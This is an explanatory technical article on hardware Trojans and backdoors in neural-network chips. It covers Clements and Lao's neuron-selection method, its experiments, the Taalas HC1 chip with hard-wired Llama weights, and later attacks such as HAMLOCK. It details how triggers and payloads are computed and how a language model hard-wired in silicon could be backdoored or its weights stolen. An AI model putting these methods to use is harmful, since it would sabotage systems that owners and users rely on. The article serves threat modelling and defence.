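In a hypothetical example, a company designs a security camera chip that detects whether a person is in a warehouse yard. The chip's weights are hard-wired. The company sends the netlist to an outside design house, which returns a layout.

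| Part | Entry for the camera chip |
|---|---|
| Goal | The chip reports an empty yard when a person wears a jacket with a particular printed pattern. All other answers stay the same. |
| Position | One engineer at the outside design house, working alone, can edit the netlist and the layout but not the masks or the finished chips. |
| Knowledge of the model | The architecture and every weight, from the netlist. |
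| Knowledge of the data | No training or test images. The engineer knows what the camera is for and can photograph similar yards. |
| Knowledge of the circuit | The whole netlist, including number formats and test circuitry, but not the tests the owner will run on finished chips. |
| Later access | None to the electronics. An accomplice has to walk past the camera in the jacket. |

The entry for position already helps the owner choose a defence. The engineer makes the change after the owner has sent the netlist, so the owner has a clean copy to compare with the layout. If the adversary were one of the owner's engineers, the netlist might contain the Trojan before the owner sent it, and the comparison would not reveal it.

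The entry for data limits what the engineer can promise an accomplice. The trigger has to recognise the jacket at different distances and in different light, so it may also respond to ordinary clothes. Suppose the engineer tests it on 10,000 photographs of people in ordinary clothes and it never fires. With 95% confidence, the true rate of accidental firing could be as high as about 0.03%. A camera that processes 100,000 images of people a day might then wrongly report an empty yard about 30 times a day, which someone could notice. This estimate also assumes the engineer's photographs resemble what the camera will see. With the owner's test images, the engineer could at least make sure the Trojan stays inactive during those tests.

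Clements and Lao's adversary has the same difficulty, because the researchers checked their Trojan on test images that this adversary would not have.

Suppose instead that the camera uses a programmable accelerator and loads its weights from a file. The engineer still knows the whole circuit, but the entry for the model becomes "none when altering the chip". The goal and position stay the same, but the entry for later access would probably have to include a way to obtain the model and a way to program the Trojan, such as a corrupted software update.

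### Common mistakes

An adversary who has the weights does not necessarily have the training data, although people often assume otherwise. Training shapes the weights, but an adversary cannot simply read the training images from them. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct parts of the training data or determine whether it included a particular example. A threat model that relies on such an attack should include it explicitly, because it is an extra step that could fail.

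An adversary who knows the model does not necessarily know the circuit either. Anyone who downloads a public network has all its weights, but a chip that runs it might round them to 8 bits, calculate the neurons in a different order, or combine several operations into one. Someone with only the model file would not know which wires to attach a trigger to. An adversary who knows the circuit also knows the model only if the chip is hard-wired and they have recovered the weights from the design.

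Researchers also sometimes confuse the knowledge an attack uses with the knowledge the adversary has when they write threat models. The *FINN-Tro* Trojan does not use the weights, for example, but anyone who controls the tool that generates the circuit could read them. A researcher who presents an attack should state the least knowledge it needs, since more people can carry out an attack that needs less. A defender should assume that the adversary knows everything their position lets them learn, even if the published attack from that position used only part of it.

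## The adversary who can read hard-wired weights

An adversary who can read a chip's hard-wired weights can calculate, before the chip is made, how the network will respond to a particular image and which internal values would have to change to produce a different output. Clements and Lao based their 2018 threat model on such an adversary in the supply chain.

The paper gives two examples of who might want to alter a chip in this way. A business that profits from sales of a medicine could tamper with a diagnostic device so that it misdiagnoses selected patients. A government could pressure a foundry, or even a designer, to alter chips meant for export. The adversary wants one trigger input to receive a wrong answer, either a specific one (a targeted attack) or any at all (an untargeted attack). All other predictions have to stay the same, since the owner will test the chip on images the adversary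 has never seen. The physical change also has to be small, so that the chip is hard to tell apart from a golden reference, a chip known to be free of Trojans.

### What comes with the position

An adversary in this position gets the weights as a by-product of ordinary work. Someone who has only a finished accelerator would have to extract them. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes one method, in which the attacker feeds known inputs to the chip, measures its power draw, and checks which candidate weight best explains the measurements. Many parts of an accelerator calculate at the same time, so their signals mix. One such attempt on a commercial accelerator did not fully succeed even on very basic networks. The survey describes recovering a network in fine detail this way as hard in practice, and many attackers settle for learning its architecture.

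A design-house engineer with the netlist of a hard-wired chip can recover the weights without taking measurements, but the netlist may not show them as numbers. To multiply an input by 5, for example, design software might build a circuit that adds the input to four times itself, and the engineer would have to recognise what that circuit does. A foundry employee starts from the layout and so has more to recover, but both can work entirely from files they already hold.

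Clements and Lao name untrusted third-party IP cores as one way for a Trojan to get into a chip, but not every core vendor knows the weights. A vendor that supplies a complete trained network as a core knows every weight in it, while one that supplies only a multiplier knows none and is no better placed to aim for a particular wrong answer than the foundry that makes a programmable accelerator.

Hard-wiring also fixes where each computation happens. A programmable accelerator may use one multiplier for thousands of neurons and, over its lifetime, for many different networks. If every neuron in a hard-wired chip has its own circuit, the adversary knows where each activation will appear. The owner cannot later invalidate the adversary's calculations by loading new weights. The adversary can therefore design the Trojan once, before manufacture, and it should work for as long as the chip does,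 without later access to the chip's internals.

A real designer might not give every neuron its own circuit. Most layers in Clements and Lao's networks are convolutional, so they apply the same small sets of weights, called filters, at every position in the image. The first layer of their network for handwritten digits has 15,680 neurons because it applies 20 filters at 784 positions, but those filters contain only 180 weights, leaving out the biases. It would be natural to build each filter once and reuse it 784 times. The adversary would still know which circuit computes a given neuron, but the Trojan would also have to act at the moment the circuit is computing that neuron.

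### Comparison with model backdoors and fault injection

Clements and Lao sort attacks on neural networks partly by when they happen. Earlier research had covered attacks during training and use, and they added a production phase between the two for hardware Trojans.

| | Trojan in a hard-wired chip | Model backdoor | Fault injection in stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the adversary knows the weights | Reads them from the design files | Usually helps to set them | Needs a copy, or flips bits blindly |
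| What changes | The circuits that compute some activations | The weights | The copy of the weights in memory |
| Inputs affected | The trigger input | Any input that carries the pattern | Usually every input |
| Access after the chip ships | A way to submit the trigger input | A way to submit an input with the pattern | Access to the working system during the attack |
| How the owner gets rid of it | Replaces the chip | Retrains or replaces the model | Reloads the weights |

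Precise fault injection needs nearly the same knowledge as this Trojan. According to *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, 10 to 20 well-chosen bit flips can reduce a network to random guessing, but the attacker has to know the architecture, the weights and how the memory stores them. In one demonstration that the survey cites, attackers made about 20 flips in under 100 seconds. An attacker without this knowledge can still sabotage a network but cannot control which input goes wrong. In another demonstration, brief clock disturbances affecting about 0.1% of cycles significantly lowered the accuracy of an accelerator whose network the attacker knew nothing about.

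The damage from fault injection is also easier to undo. Flipped bits affect every later answer until the owner reloads the weights, and if the chip is also training the network, further training can often repair the damage. An owner who finds a Trojan in a hard-wired chip cannot correct the circuit, but could stop using the chip for anything important or perhaps filter its inputs.

Fault injection can also plant a model backdoor. *Deep TROJ* (2024) describes an earlier attack, TBT, that did this by flipping bits in the memory of a network already in use, without access to its training. Hard-wired weights block that route, although a supply-chain adversary could still change them in the design files. Clements and Lao allow their adversary to make such changes but do not test them, and concentrate on the circuits that do the calculations.

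That choice affects what the owner can find. In slides for a related talk, *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Network Operations*, Clements and Lao (2018) point out that nobody can discover this attack by examining the network's architecture or weights. This is true as long as the Trojan doesn't change the weights. If the adversary had changed a hard-wired weight, the owner could in principle recover the weights from the returned layout and compare them with the trained model.

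Searching for the trigger from the outside is also harder. Some tools look for model backdoors by finding the smallest change to an input that produces a wrong answer. In *Security of Neural Networks from Hardware Perspective*, Xu, Arafin and Qu (2021) argue that these tools do not help with hardware Trojans, because an input that partly matches the trigger does not move the answer towards the wrong label. When a Trojan is either on or off, the search lacks the partial responses that often guide it to a model backdoor.

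### Finding the neurons to change

The adversary begins by choosing an image $\tilde{x}$ and a layer $l$ to attack, then splits the network at that layer:

$$H_{l-1} = F_{0:l-1}(\tilde{x}), \qquad H_l = f_l(W_l \cdot H_{l-1}), \qquad \text{scores} = F_{l+1:L}(H_l)$$

Here $F_{0:l-1}$ stands for all the layers before layer $l$, and $F_{l+1:L}$ for all the layers after it. The chip computes one score for each possible answer and uses the scores to pick its answer. Splitting the network this way requires knowing only its architecture.

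The adversary then runs the image $\tilde{x}$ through every layer up to and including $l$ to find the activations that will enter and leave layer $l$. This requires the weights of those layers and knowledge of the chip's arithmetic, since a chip that rounds its numbers will produce slightly different activations from a program that does not. The adversary needs no training data and no other image.

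Changing every activation in the layer would be wasteful, so the adversary has to find out which ones matter most to the answer. The tool for this is the derivative, which tells how much a score would change if one activation rose slightly. Calculating it requires all the weights after layer $l$. Let $d_{c,i}$ be the derivative of the score for answer $c$ with respect to neuron $i$, and let $p$ be the answer the network currently gives. For an untargeted attack, Clements and Lao rank the neurons by

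$$S_i = \beta_p\,|d^{-}_{p,i}| + \beta_s \sum_{c \neq p} d^{+}_{c,i}$$

The minus sign keeps only negative derivatives, and the plus sign keeps only positive ones. A neuron therefore ranks highly if raising its activation lowers the score of the current answer or raises the scores of other answers. The constants $\beta_p$ and $\beta_s$ balance these two effects. The targeted version adds a term for the answer the adversary wants and separately ranks neurons whose activations are worth lowering.

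The adversary raises the top-ranked activation, recalculates the ranking, and repeats this until the network's answer changes. No activation may go beyond the range the unmodified network could produce. Once a neuron reaches that limit, the search moves on to others. The payload has to add the difference between the final activations and the original ones.

Clements and Lao adapted a method for making adversarial examples that tries to alter as few values as possible, rather than altering many values slightly as some other methods do. This suits hardware, where each additional neuron means another change to the circuit.

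#### A case with two neurons

Suppose layer $l$ has only two neurons, with activations $h_1 = 1.0$ and $h_2 = 0.2$, and the network chooses between two answers with these scores:

$$A = h_1, \qquad B = 0.2\,h_1 + 1.5\,h_2$$

For this input, A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the network answers A. The lead of A over B is

$$A - B = 0.8\,h_1 - 1.5\,h_2 = 0.5$$

To make the network answer B, the adversary can either raise $h_2$ by more than 0.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.333 or lower $h_1$ by more than 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. The second neuron needs the smaller change, and it also ranks first. With both constants set to 1, $h_2$ scores 1.5 and $h_1$ scores only 0.2.

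If the weight of 1.5 were 0.1 instead, A would still score 1.0, but B would score 0.22, so A would lead by 0.78. The adversary would have to raise $h_2$ by more than 7.8 or lower $h_1$ by more than 0.975, so the first neuron would now be the better target. The activations are the same in both cases, and a programmable accelerator could run either network on the same circuit. Without the weights, an adversary couldn't tell which neuron to change or by how much.

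Limits on activations can make the attack harder. With the original weights, suppose that $h_2$ cannot exceed 0.5. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 brings B up to 0.95, which is not quite enough. The adversary must also lower $h_1$ by more than 0.0625, so the payload has to change two neurons.

The derivatives are constant in this example, but in a real network they change with the activations, so the search recalculates them after every step. It takes whichever step looks best at that point, so it finds a small change but not necessarily the smallest.

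### The 2018 experiments

Clements and Lao tested the method on two seven-layer networks. One classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small black-and-white images, with over 99% accuracy. The other sorted the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes with over 80% accuracy. They attacked every layer, tried targeted and untargeted attacks, and repeated each experiment at least 1,000 times.

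The trigger input was either a random image or a "well-crafted" one, which should look normal to a person. In every setting, at least 95% of trigger inputs received the intended wrong answer, and in most settings all of them did. Predictions on the test images stayed the same throughout.

The number of neurons they had to change varied much more. For the digit network and well-crafted triggers, multiplying the reported percentages by the size of each layer gives these approximate counts:

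| Layer | Neurons in the layer | Changed for any wrong answer | Changed for a chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,680 | 0.17% (27) | 0.18% (28) |
| 2 | 31,360 | 0.08% (25) | 0.06% (19) |
| 3 | 11,760 | 0.04% (5) | 0.14% (16) |
| 4 | 15,680 | 0.13% (20) | 0.09% (14) |
| 5 | 5,880 | 0.03% (2) | 0.39% (23) |
| 6 | 150 | 0.67% (1) | 1.83% (3) |
| 7 | 10 | 10.00% (1) | 22.17% (2) |

The paper's best-known figure, 0.03% of the neurons in layer 5, or about two neurons, is for an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer will do. Clements and Lao's targeted attack, which forces a particular wrong answer, requires changing 0.39% of the layer, or about 23 neurons. Their abstract, however, attaches the 0.03% to an attack that makes the network give "a specified class", so anyone who cites the figure should make clear that it applies to the untargeted attack.

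Layers 2 and 4 show that the search can miss better solutions. A successful targeted attack also counts as a successful untargeted attack, so the untargeted attack should never need more changes than the targeted one. But in layer 2 the untargeted attack used about 25 neurons on average and the targeted attack used 19, probably because only the targeted attack could lower activations as well as raise them. These counts are therefore upper limits on what a more patient adversary would need.

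Attacking a later layer usually takes fewer changes, because the disturbance passes through fewer calculations where it could fade. In the last layer, a single neuron was enough. This pattern is hard to see in the percentages, because one neuron in a ten-neuron layer is already 10%.

The number of neurons an attack has to change also depends on the trigger image. In layer 2 of the photograph network, a targeted attack changed about 30 neurons with a random image and about 266 with a well-crafted one. A trained network probably favors one answer much more strongly when it processes a real photograph than when it processes noise, so overturning that answer takes more changes. The adversary has to weigh the smaller change that a random image allows against the greater risk that a person will notice it.

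The owner's choice of activation function also affected how many neurons an attack needed. A targeted attack on layer 5 of the digit network with a random image needed about 89 neurons when the function kept activations between −1 and 1, but about five when the function had no upper limit. Clements and Lao conclude that some network designs are more secure than others at the hardware level. A real chip would always have some upper limit, because its number format has a maximum value.

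### Weak points in the demonstration

Each Trojan in these experiments works for one image, so an adversary who wants a second image misread has to calculate and build another Trojan. This fits poorly with the example of the diagnostic device, because the selected patients have not yet been scanned when the foundry makes the chip, and the adversary has no activations to prepare a trigger for. The attack suits a system that accepts digital files much better, such as one that checks uploaded photographs, because an accomplice can submit the exact file the adversary used in the calculation. Even then, the system might resize or compress the file before the chip receives it.

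Clements and Lao mention that a trigger could accept activations that are merely close to the expected ones. But they do not report how close the match had to be in their experiments, or whether the attack survived changes to the image such as noise or a different camera angle. Without these details, the perfect result on the test images is less impressive than it sounds, because two different images almost never produce identical activations throughout a layer, and a trigger that requires an exact match would therefore pass the test almost automatically.

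The researchers took each well-crafted trigger from the test set, a source that the threat model rules out, and tested stealth on the remaining images. This inconsistency is probably not serious, because anyone can write a digit and photograph it, and the random images needed no data. It would matter more where realistic images are hard to get, as with medical scans of a rare disease.

A more important gap is the lack of a circuit. Clements and Lao outline possible designs but report no area, power or delay measurements. They measure the Trojan's size by the number of neurons it changes, which covers only the payload. The trigger also has to recognise activations from the previous layer, and in the digit network layer 5 receives 3,920 of them. A Trojan that changes two neurons could still need a large trigger if it checks many of those values. An adversary could save space by checking only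 a few, but the trigger would then be more likely to fire by accident. Without a circuit, there is no way to know how small the trigger could be while still rarely firing by accident.

Researchers have also objected that such attacks assume too much knowledge. *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* calls the threat model behind some earlier Trojans impractical because it assumes access to the model, the software tools and the hardware platform. Grailoo, Leier and Pagliarini, in *Hardware Trojans for Confidence Reduction and Misclassifications on Neural Networks*, present their own Trojans as feasible because these Trojans need no access to the model. The objection is strong for programmable accelerators but much weaker for hard-wired chips, because the company that makes the chip necessarily receives the model.

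### Whether anyone has built the circuit

Clements and Lao (2019) returned to the subject in a conference paper, *Hardware Trojan Design on Neural Networks*. Chen, Huang and colleagues, who describe it together with the 2018 paper in *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, write that the payload flips output bits of the activation function in a few neurons of a hidden layer. Xu, Arafin and Qu appear to mean the 2019 paper when they mention gates that modify the activation function. Neither description mentions a manufactured chip or a test on a board, so there is no good evidence that anyone has built this attack in hardware.

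Chen and colleagues also write that Clements and Lao modify an input image to trigger the Trojan, but in the 2018 paper the method for making adversarial examples changes the activations, not the image. Chen and colleagues are right that the attack's main limitation is that it affects only the image the adversary has prepared.

Chen and colleagues put Trojans into a circuit-level design of a digit-reading network, adding an average of 0.4% to the area and 0.33% to the power consumption. These figures are encouraging for an adversary, but this kind of Trojan doesn't calculate anything from the weights. It waits for a particular sequence of inputs and then sends wrong data through the network. In one test, the Trojan corrupted a single path carrying pixels, and accuracy fell only from 99.64% to 96.96%. Neural networks tolerate many small errors, so an adversary who picks a target without analyzing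 the weights may achieve very little.

The restriction to one image may be easier to overcome. In *NeuroAttack*, Venceslai, Marchisio and colleagues (2020) assume an adversary with the same knowledge. Their trigger is a pattern of noise that the adversary can add to different images. The pattern pushes one chosen neuron above a threshold, and the Trojan then flips selected bits in the weights. *NeuroAttack* reports that four well-chosen flips could lower a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79% to about 10%, no better than guessing.

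This adversary gains a reusable trigger but gives up control over the wrong answer, since the flips damage the network's overall accuracy. The attack also depends more on data than its threat model suggests. To choose the bits, Venceslai and colleagues measure how each weight affects the network's errors, which requires correctly labeled images. To set the threshold, they need to know how strongly the chosen neuron responds to ordinary images. An adversary could collect and label similar images, but the results might be worse than in experiments that used the standard datasets. Venceslai and colleagues tested their attack only in simulation.

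### The six-part statement for this adversary

The 2018 paper contains nearly everything needed for a six-part statement, but some of its assumptions are too broad. The version below excludes core vendors who supply only part of the network and limits the goal to what the experiments tested. It also states how the trigger input reaches the chip, which the paper does not specify.

| Part | Entry |
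|---|---|
| Goal | The network gives a wrong answer, either a chosen one or any, for one image prepared in advance. All its other answers stay the same. |
| Position | Someone at the design house or foundry of a chip with hard-wired weights, who can change the circuit before the chip ships. |
| Knowledge of the model | The architecture and every weight, either directly from the design files or after some reverse engineering. |
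| Knowledge of the data | No training or test images. The adversary knows what the network is for and can make or collect a suitable trigger image. |
| Knowledge of the circuit | Where each activation in the chosen layer appears and in what number format. If neurons share circuits, also when it appears. |
| Later access | None to the chip's internals. The adversary or an accomplice must be able to submit the prepared image so that it reaches the chip essentially unchanged. |

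## Chips that now carry built-in models

In 2018, Clements and Lao supposed that designers would one day build a network's weights into a chip. At least one company has since done this with a language model. In February 2026, the Toronto startup Taalas announced HC1, a chip whose circuit contains Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available Meta model with about 8 billion weights. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes HC1 with a 6-nanometre process. The chip has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, close to the largest size that current equipment can print.

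In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, claims that HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second for each user. He says this is nearly ten times the previous best, with a tenth of the power consumption and a twentieth of the build cost. These are the company's own figures. Bajic also admits that Taalas rounded the model's weights so coarsely that its answers are somewhat worse than those the same model gives on graphics processors.

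AMD announced on 6 August 2026 that it had agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval (AMD, 2026). On 17 November, AMD said it had completed the purchase (Park, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). Park, citing AMD's quarterly report, gives the price as about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on Taalas meeting certain conditions.

AMD's purchase of Taalas shows that a major company takes hard-wired language models seriously, but they are not yet in wide use. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) calls HC1 a test chip, and Taalas offered it to the public as a trial service. AMD plans to combine the technology with its Instinct graphics processors. *AMD-Aktie* (2026), a German report on the completed deal, notes that AMD has given no date for the first products.

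### How the weights get into the metal

A chip has transistors at the bottom and many layers of metal wiring above them. Mask ROM is read-only memory that stores data in the pattern of this wiring, which the foundry prints using masks. In the simplest kind, each memory cell is a transistor that stores a 1 or a 0 depending on whether it is connected to a particular wire.

HC1 keeps its weights in a more elaborate kind of mask ROM. Bajic told The Next Platform that a single transistor stores four bits and also does the multiplication for them. He said the method is fully digital and called it a "clever trick". The company keeps it secret.

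A hypothetical circuit shows how this could work, though Taalas may do it differently. A four-bit weight can take 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. Suppose an activation of 3 arrives. The circuit multiplies it once by each of the 16 possible weights and puts the products on 16 wires. Each transistor that uses this activation is connected to the wire for its weight, so a transistor with a weight of 5 receives 15. The choice of wire encodes the weight, and no transistor needs its own multiplier.

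If each weight used one transistor, the 8 billion weights would take up about 15% of HC1's transistors. The real share is probably higher, because HC1 mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights, and a 6-bit weight presumably needs more than one transistor. The weights total between 3 and 6 gigabytes, all stored in the wiring.

Taalas changes only two of a chip's more than 100 layers for each new model, SiliconANGLE reports. The Next Platform specifies that these are metal layers. The transistors stay where they are. Taalas says it can produce working hardware within two months of receiving a model. Nobody can load a different model into a finished chip.

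Two things on the chip do stay writable. One is the working memory, which holds numbers that the model has calculated for earlier tokens and will need again. The other is a set of small add-ons called low-rank adapters, which let an owner fine-tune the model after manufacture. For one layer, an adapter works like this:

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

Here $x$ is the list of incoming activations, $W$ is the hard-wired table of weights, and $A$ and $B$ are two much smaller tables that the owner trains and loads. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If $A$ has 16 rows and $B$ has 16 columns, they contain 131,072 numbers in total, or 0.8% as many. The owner can therefore change what the layer calculates by loading new values for $A$ and $B$, without altering the hard-wired weights.

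A small network built into an FPGA, such as the one *FINN-Tro* attacks, is a weaker case of hard-wiring because the owner can replace the circuit and the foundry that made the blank FPGA never sees the weights.

| Chip | What the foundry receives | How the owner can change the model later |
|---|---|---|
| Programmable accelerator | The layout, without any weights | Load new weights |
| FPGA with a built-in network | The layout of a blank FPGA, without any weights | Load a new configuration file |
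| Mask-ROM chip with a public model | The layout, including a rounded copy of weights that anyone can download | Load an adapter, or order new chips |
| Mask-ROM chip with a secret model | The layout, including weights that the foundry would otherwise never see | Load an adapter, or order new chips |

### Whether the foundry can read the weights

The 2018 threat model assumes that an adversary who has the design of a hard-wired chip knows the weights. This must be true in principle for a chip like HC1. It stores its weights only in its metal, so the masks for the metal must contain them in some form.

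A mask contains shapes rather than numbers, so someone at the foundry who wanted to read the weights would have to work out which connections store weights, what value each connection represents, and where each weight belongs in the model. Clements and Lao did not have to consider this kind of reverse engineering, since their experiments started from the weights.

A determined foundry could probably work out how the weights are encoded before long. If it has made chips for two different models, it can compare the two sets of masks, and the layers that differ will show where the weights are. It can then compare the connections with Llama's public weights to find out what they mean. If connections to the twelfth wire keep turning up where Llama's weights are close to 0.03, that wire almost certainly stands for a value near 0.03. The match will not be perfect because Taalas rounded the weights,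 but 8 billion examples are enough to make up for that.

Once a foundry has used a public model to decode the storage scheme, it can read any secret model later put on the same kind of chip, because the rest of the design stays the same. To prevent this, the designer would have to change or scramble the scheme for each customer, but the foundry would also have the layout of any circuit that did the unscrambling. A secret key loaded after manufacture might help, but it would require extra circuitry, and the design saves most of its space by having very little.

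The foundry might not need to decode anything. The Next Platform writes that Taalas developed its two-month process with TSMC, so some of the foundry's engineers may already understand the design well. It also counts 14 patent filings under Bajic's name. Patents have to explain how an invention works, although these may not cover the storage method. The secrecy of the method is therefore a poor reason to assume in a threat model that the foundry does not know the weights, though none of this suggests that TSMC has done anything wrong.

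Some other positions in the supply chain matter less for this chip. Bajic says Taalas designed everything from scratch and bought no ready-made parts, which would rule out a malicious IP core vendor. But he also writes that the company relies on external partners, whom he does not name, so outsiders may still have access to parts of the design.

Taalas's own engineers have the easiest access because they control the tools that turn a model into a layout, which gives them the same power as the maker of a model compiler. Taalas had 25 employees in February, according to The Next Platform. With a team that small, an outsider looking for an accomplice has few people to approach, but there may also be few engineers free to check each other's changes, especially on a two-month schedule.

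### Public weights and secret weights

A foundry insider's advantage is knowing how the chip stores Llama's weights and being able to change them. Knowing the weights themselves gives no special advantage, because anyone can download Llama.

The weights stored on the chip differ slightly from the public ones because the chip rounds them. For example, if the downloaded model has a weight of 0.37 and the chip can only store multiples of 0.25, the chip will use 0.25. An outsider who calculates with 0.37 will get slightly wrong activations. Over thousands of weights, some of these errors cancel and others add up. An adversary who wants a trigger to fire on exact activations therefore needs the chip's version of the weights, which the foundry can recover from the masks but an outsider can only guess.

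Changing a weight is also unusually easy in mask ROM. In the hypothetical circuit above, moving one connection to the next wire changes a weight from 5 to 6 without adding transistors or enlarging the chip. A set of such changes could give the network a model backdoor. An owner who can read the chip's internal results could detect the changes by comparing those results with the exact numbers a clean chip should produce. This works because the arithmetic is digital and an altered weight is always active. A Trojan with its own trigger circuit would stay hidden from that comparison until it was triggered.

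A Trojan with a trigger circuit needs transistors, and these are in the layers that Taalas reuses for every model, so the Trojan would also be in the chips for all later models. But the adversary could calculate a precise payload only for models whose weights were available at the time. For later models, the adversary would be in much the same situation as someone who tampers with a programmable accelerator. A threat model for this kind of chip should therefore specify whether the adversary can change the two metal layers, the shared layers, or both.

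If the weights are secret, the foundry could steal them. Paresh Kharya, who runs product development at Taalas, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as having a reasonable number of chips made for it. If that is roughly right, the mask files contain something far more valuable than the chips. A thief could run the stolen model on ordinary graphics processors, and even a perfect inspection of the finished chips would not reveal the theft, because copying the weights leaves the hardware unchanged.

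When a model runs on a programmable accelerator, someone could copy its weights from the server. Hard-wiring the weights into the chip may reduce that risk, because the server no longer needs a file with the complete model. But the chip's designer and foundry then receive the weights, which they would not otherwise need. Buyers of the finished chip could also try to recover the weights by removing its layers one at a time and photographing the metal, though this would be much harder than copying a file. An owner who worries about the foundry could have different factories make different layers, so that the factory that makes the transistors never receives the weights.

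A threat model should list theft and sabotage as separate adversary goals, because a thief never has to change the chip. Both start from the same files, and an adversary who has stolen the weights already has much of what is needed to design a precise Trojan.

A large model would have to be split across several chips, so the design files for one chip would contain only part of the network. Taalas's planned second chip, HC2, is supposed to hold about 20 billion weights. DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion, would need about 34 of them, close to The Next Platform's guess of 35. Clements and Lao's method uses all the weights after the attacked layer, and the files for a single chip would not include them unless it was the last in the chain. A foundry that made all 34 chips would have the whole model, though an engineer there might have access to only one of the designs.

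### How far the 2018 results apply

Clements and Lao attacked two small image classifiers, so their results can be applied to a chip like HC1 only by inference from how language models work. The rest of this comparison relies on such inference, not experimental evidence.

The number of weights is probably not a serious obstacle, because the search for neurons to change relies on derivatives, which developers routinely calculate when they train models with billions of weights. The proportion of neurons that the attack had to change in 2018, however, varied widely between layers and gives no useful estimate for a language model. A Trojan of 1,000 transistors would equal only about 0.000002% of HC1's transistors, but it could still be noticeable because the adversary would have to fit it into a very crowded layout, next to the right wires.

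If each weight has its own transistor, the assumption that every calculation has a fixed place on the chip looks more realistic now than it did in 2018. But a language model reuses each weight for every token, so the Trojan would have to act on the right token as well as in the right place.

An exact trigger also works better in text than in photographs, because a typed sentence can reach the chip exactly as the adversary planned. But the surrounding text can interfere with the trigger, because in most layers the activations for a word depend on everything before it, including any operator instructions the adversary has never seen.

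An adversary could avoid this by placing the trigger at the model's first step, which looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token regardless of context. The trigger could activate on a particular series of tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ possible series of three, although the adversary would have to pick one that ordinary users would not type.

The payload's goal is harder to define for a language model than for an image classifier. An image classifier gives one answer, and the attack succeeds if that answer is wrong. A language model produces a long series of tokens and feeds each one back in to predict the next. Changing a single token, such as "safe" to "unsafe", might redirect the rest of the answer, or the model might correct itself in the next sentence. To force a particular paragraph, the payload would probably have to act many times. Many systems also choose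 tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different text. "A wrong answer" is therefore too vague a goal, and the threat model has to specify whether the adversary wants to change one word, dictate the whole text or just make the reply worse.

Adapters can change activations after the chip has left the factory, a problem the 2018 adversary did not have. Suppose the Trojan fires when a certain activation is between 0.75 and 0.85, and the adversary has calculated that the trigger prompt produces 0.80. The owner then loads an adapter that adds 0.12 to that activation. The trigger prompt now produces 0.92 and fails to fire the Trojan, while a harmless prompt that used to produce 0.70 produces 0.82 and fires it.

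Because an owner can load adapters, the adversary can no longer be sure, before manufacture, how the chip will respond to a given input. The owner should not count on this as a defence. The adversary could place the trigger before the first layer that an adapter affects, or widen the trigger's range and accept more accidental firing, and some owners may never load an adapter. The entry for later access should state who can load adapters and whether the adversary can see them.

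## Attacks that combine a Trojan with a second point of access

An adversary who tampers with a programmable accelerator before manufacture does not have the weights, so they need a second point of access to cause a particular wrong answer. They can get it once the chip is running a network in someone's device, or elsewhere in the supply chain if the company that makes the chip also handles the model. Warnecke and colleagues used a Trojan that the adversary programs after the chip has shipped. *HAMLOCK*, which appeared at USENIX Security in August 2026, divides the attack between the network's weights and the circuit.

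### Programming the Trojan after the chip has shipped

Warnecke and colleagues divide their attack into four stages. Before manufacture, the adversary adds a circuit that can replace a few weights as they arrive, but leaves the storage for the replacement values empty. Once the chips are in use, the adversary obtains the trained network and works out which weights to replace. The adversary converts the new values to the accelerator's number format and loads them into the Trojan. From then on, the chip swaps the weights whenever it runs that network, and a small pattern in the input image makes the network give the wrong answer.

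The Trojan can store very few weights, so the adversary looks for a backdoor that changes as few as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad f_{w+\Delta}(x) = \text{stop} \quad \text{and} \quad f_{w+\Delta}(x+T) = \text{right of way}$$

Here $w$ is the list of original weights, $\Delta$ is the list of changes, and $\|\Delta\|_0$ is the number of nonzero changes. $f_{w+\Delta}$ is the network with the changed weights, $x$ is a picture of a stop sign, and $T$ is the pattern. Ideally both conditions hold for every picture, but the researchers accepted a 90% success rate when comparing solutions. They used 30 photographs they took of stop signs in their own city, so the attack needed no training data.

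Rounding makes it harder to keep the number of changed weights small. Accelerators often store each weight as one of 256 levels spread evenly over the range of the weights. If the weights run from −1 to 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart. If the backdoor raises one weight to 5, the range becomes −1 to 5 and the levels are about 0.024 apart, so nearly every stored number changes. When Warnecke and colleagues minimised only the number of changes, they found a backdoor that needed just two, but after rounding, about 43,700 stored weights were different. When they also penalised large changes, they found a backdoor that needed seven changes, and rounding did not add any.

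That result also depended on a fairly large pattern. The same method needed seven changes for a pattern covering 6.25% of the image, 63 for one covering 4% and 617 for one covering 1%. People notice a larger pattern more easily on a real sign, so the adversary has to choose between storing more changes in the chip and using a more visible pattern.

The number of changes needed also depended on the type of network. With a pattern covering 2.25% of the image, the network in the main experiment needed 80 changes, while three others needed between 499 and 654. Size alone does not explain the difference, because a face recognition network with more than 10 million weights in its last layer needed only five changes, with a pattern covering 7% of the image.

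#### The traffic-sign test

The researchers tested the Trojan on a real board by putting it into the Xilinx accelerator and using the 6.25% pattern. They chose a version with 30 replacement weights, which they reported as 0.069% of the model's parameters. That percentage matches the last layer alone, which has roughly 43,700 weights and is the only layer the attack changes. The share of the whole network would be far smaller, since it has millions of weights. The Trojan enlarged the accelerator's circuit by 0.24% and did not slow it down.

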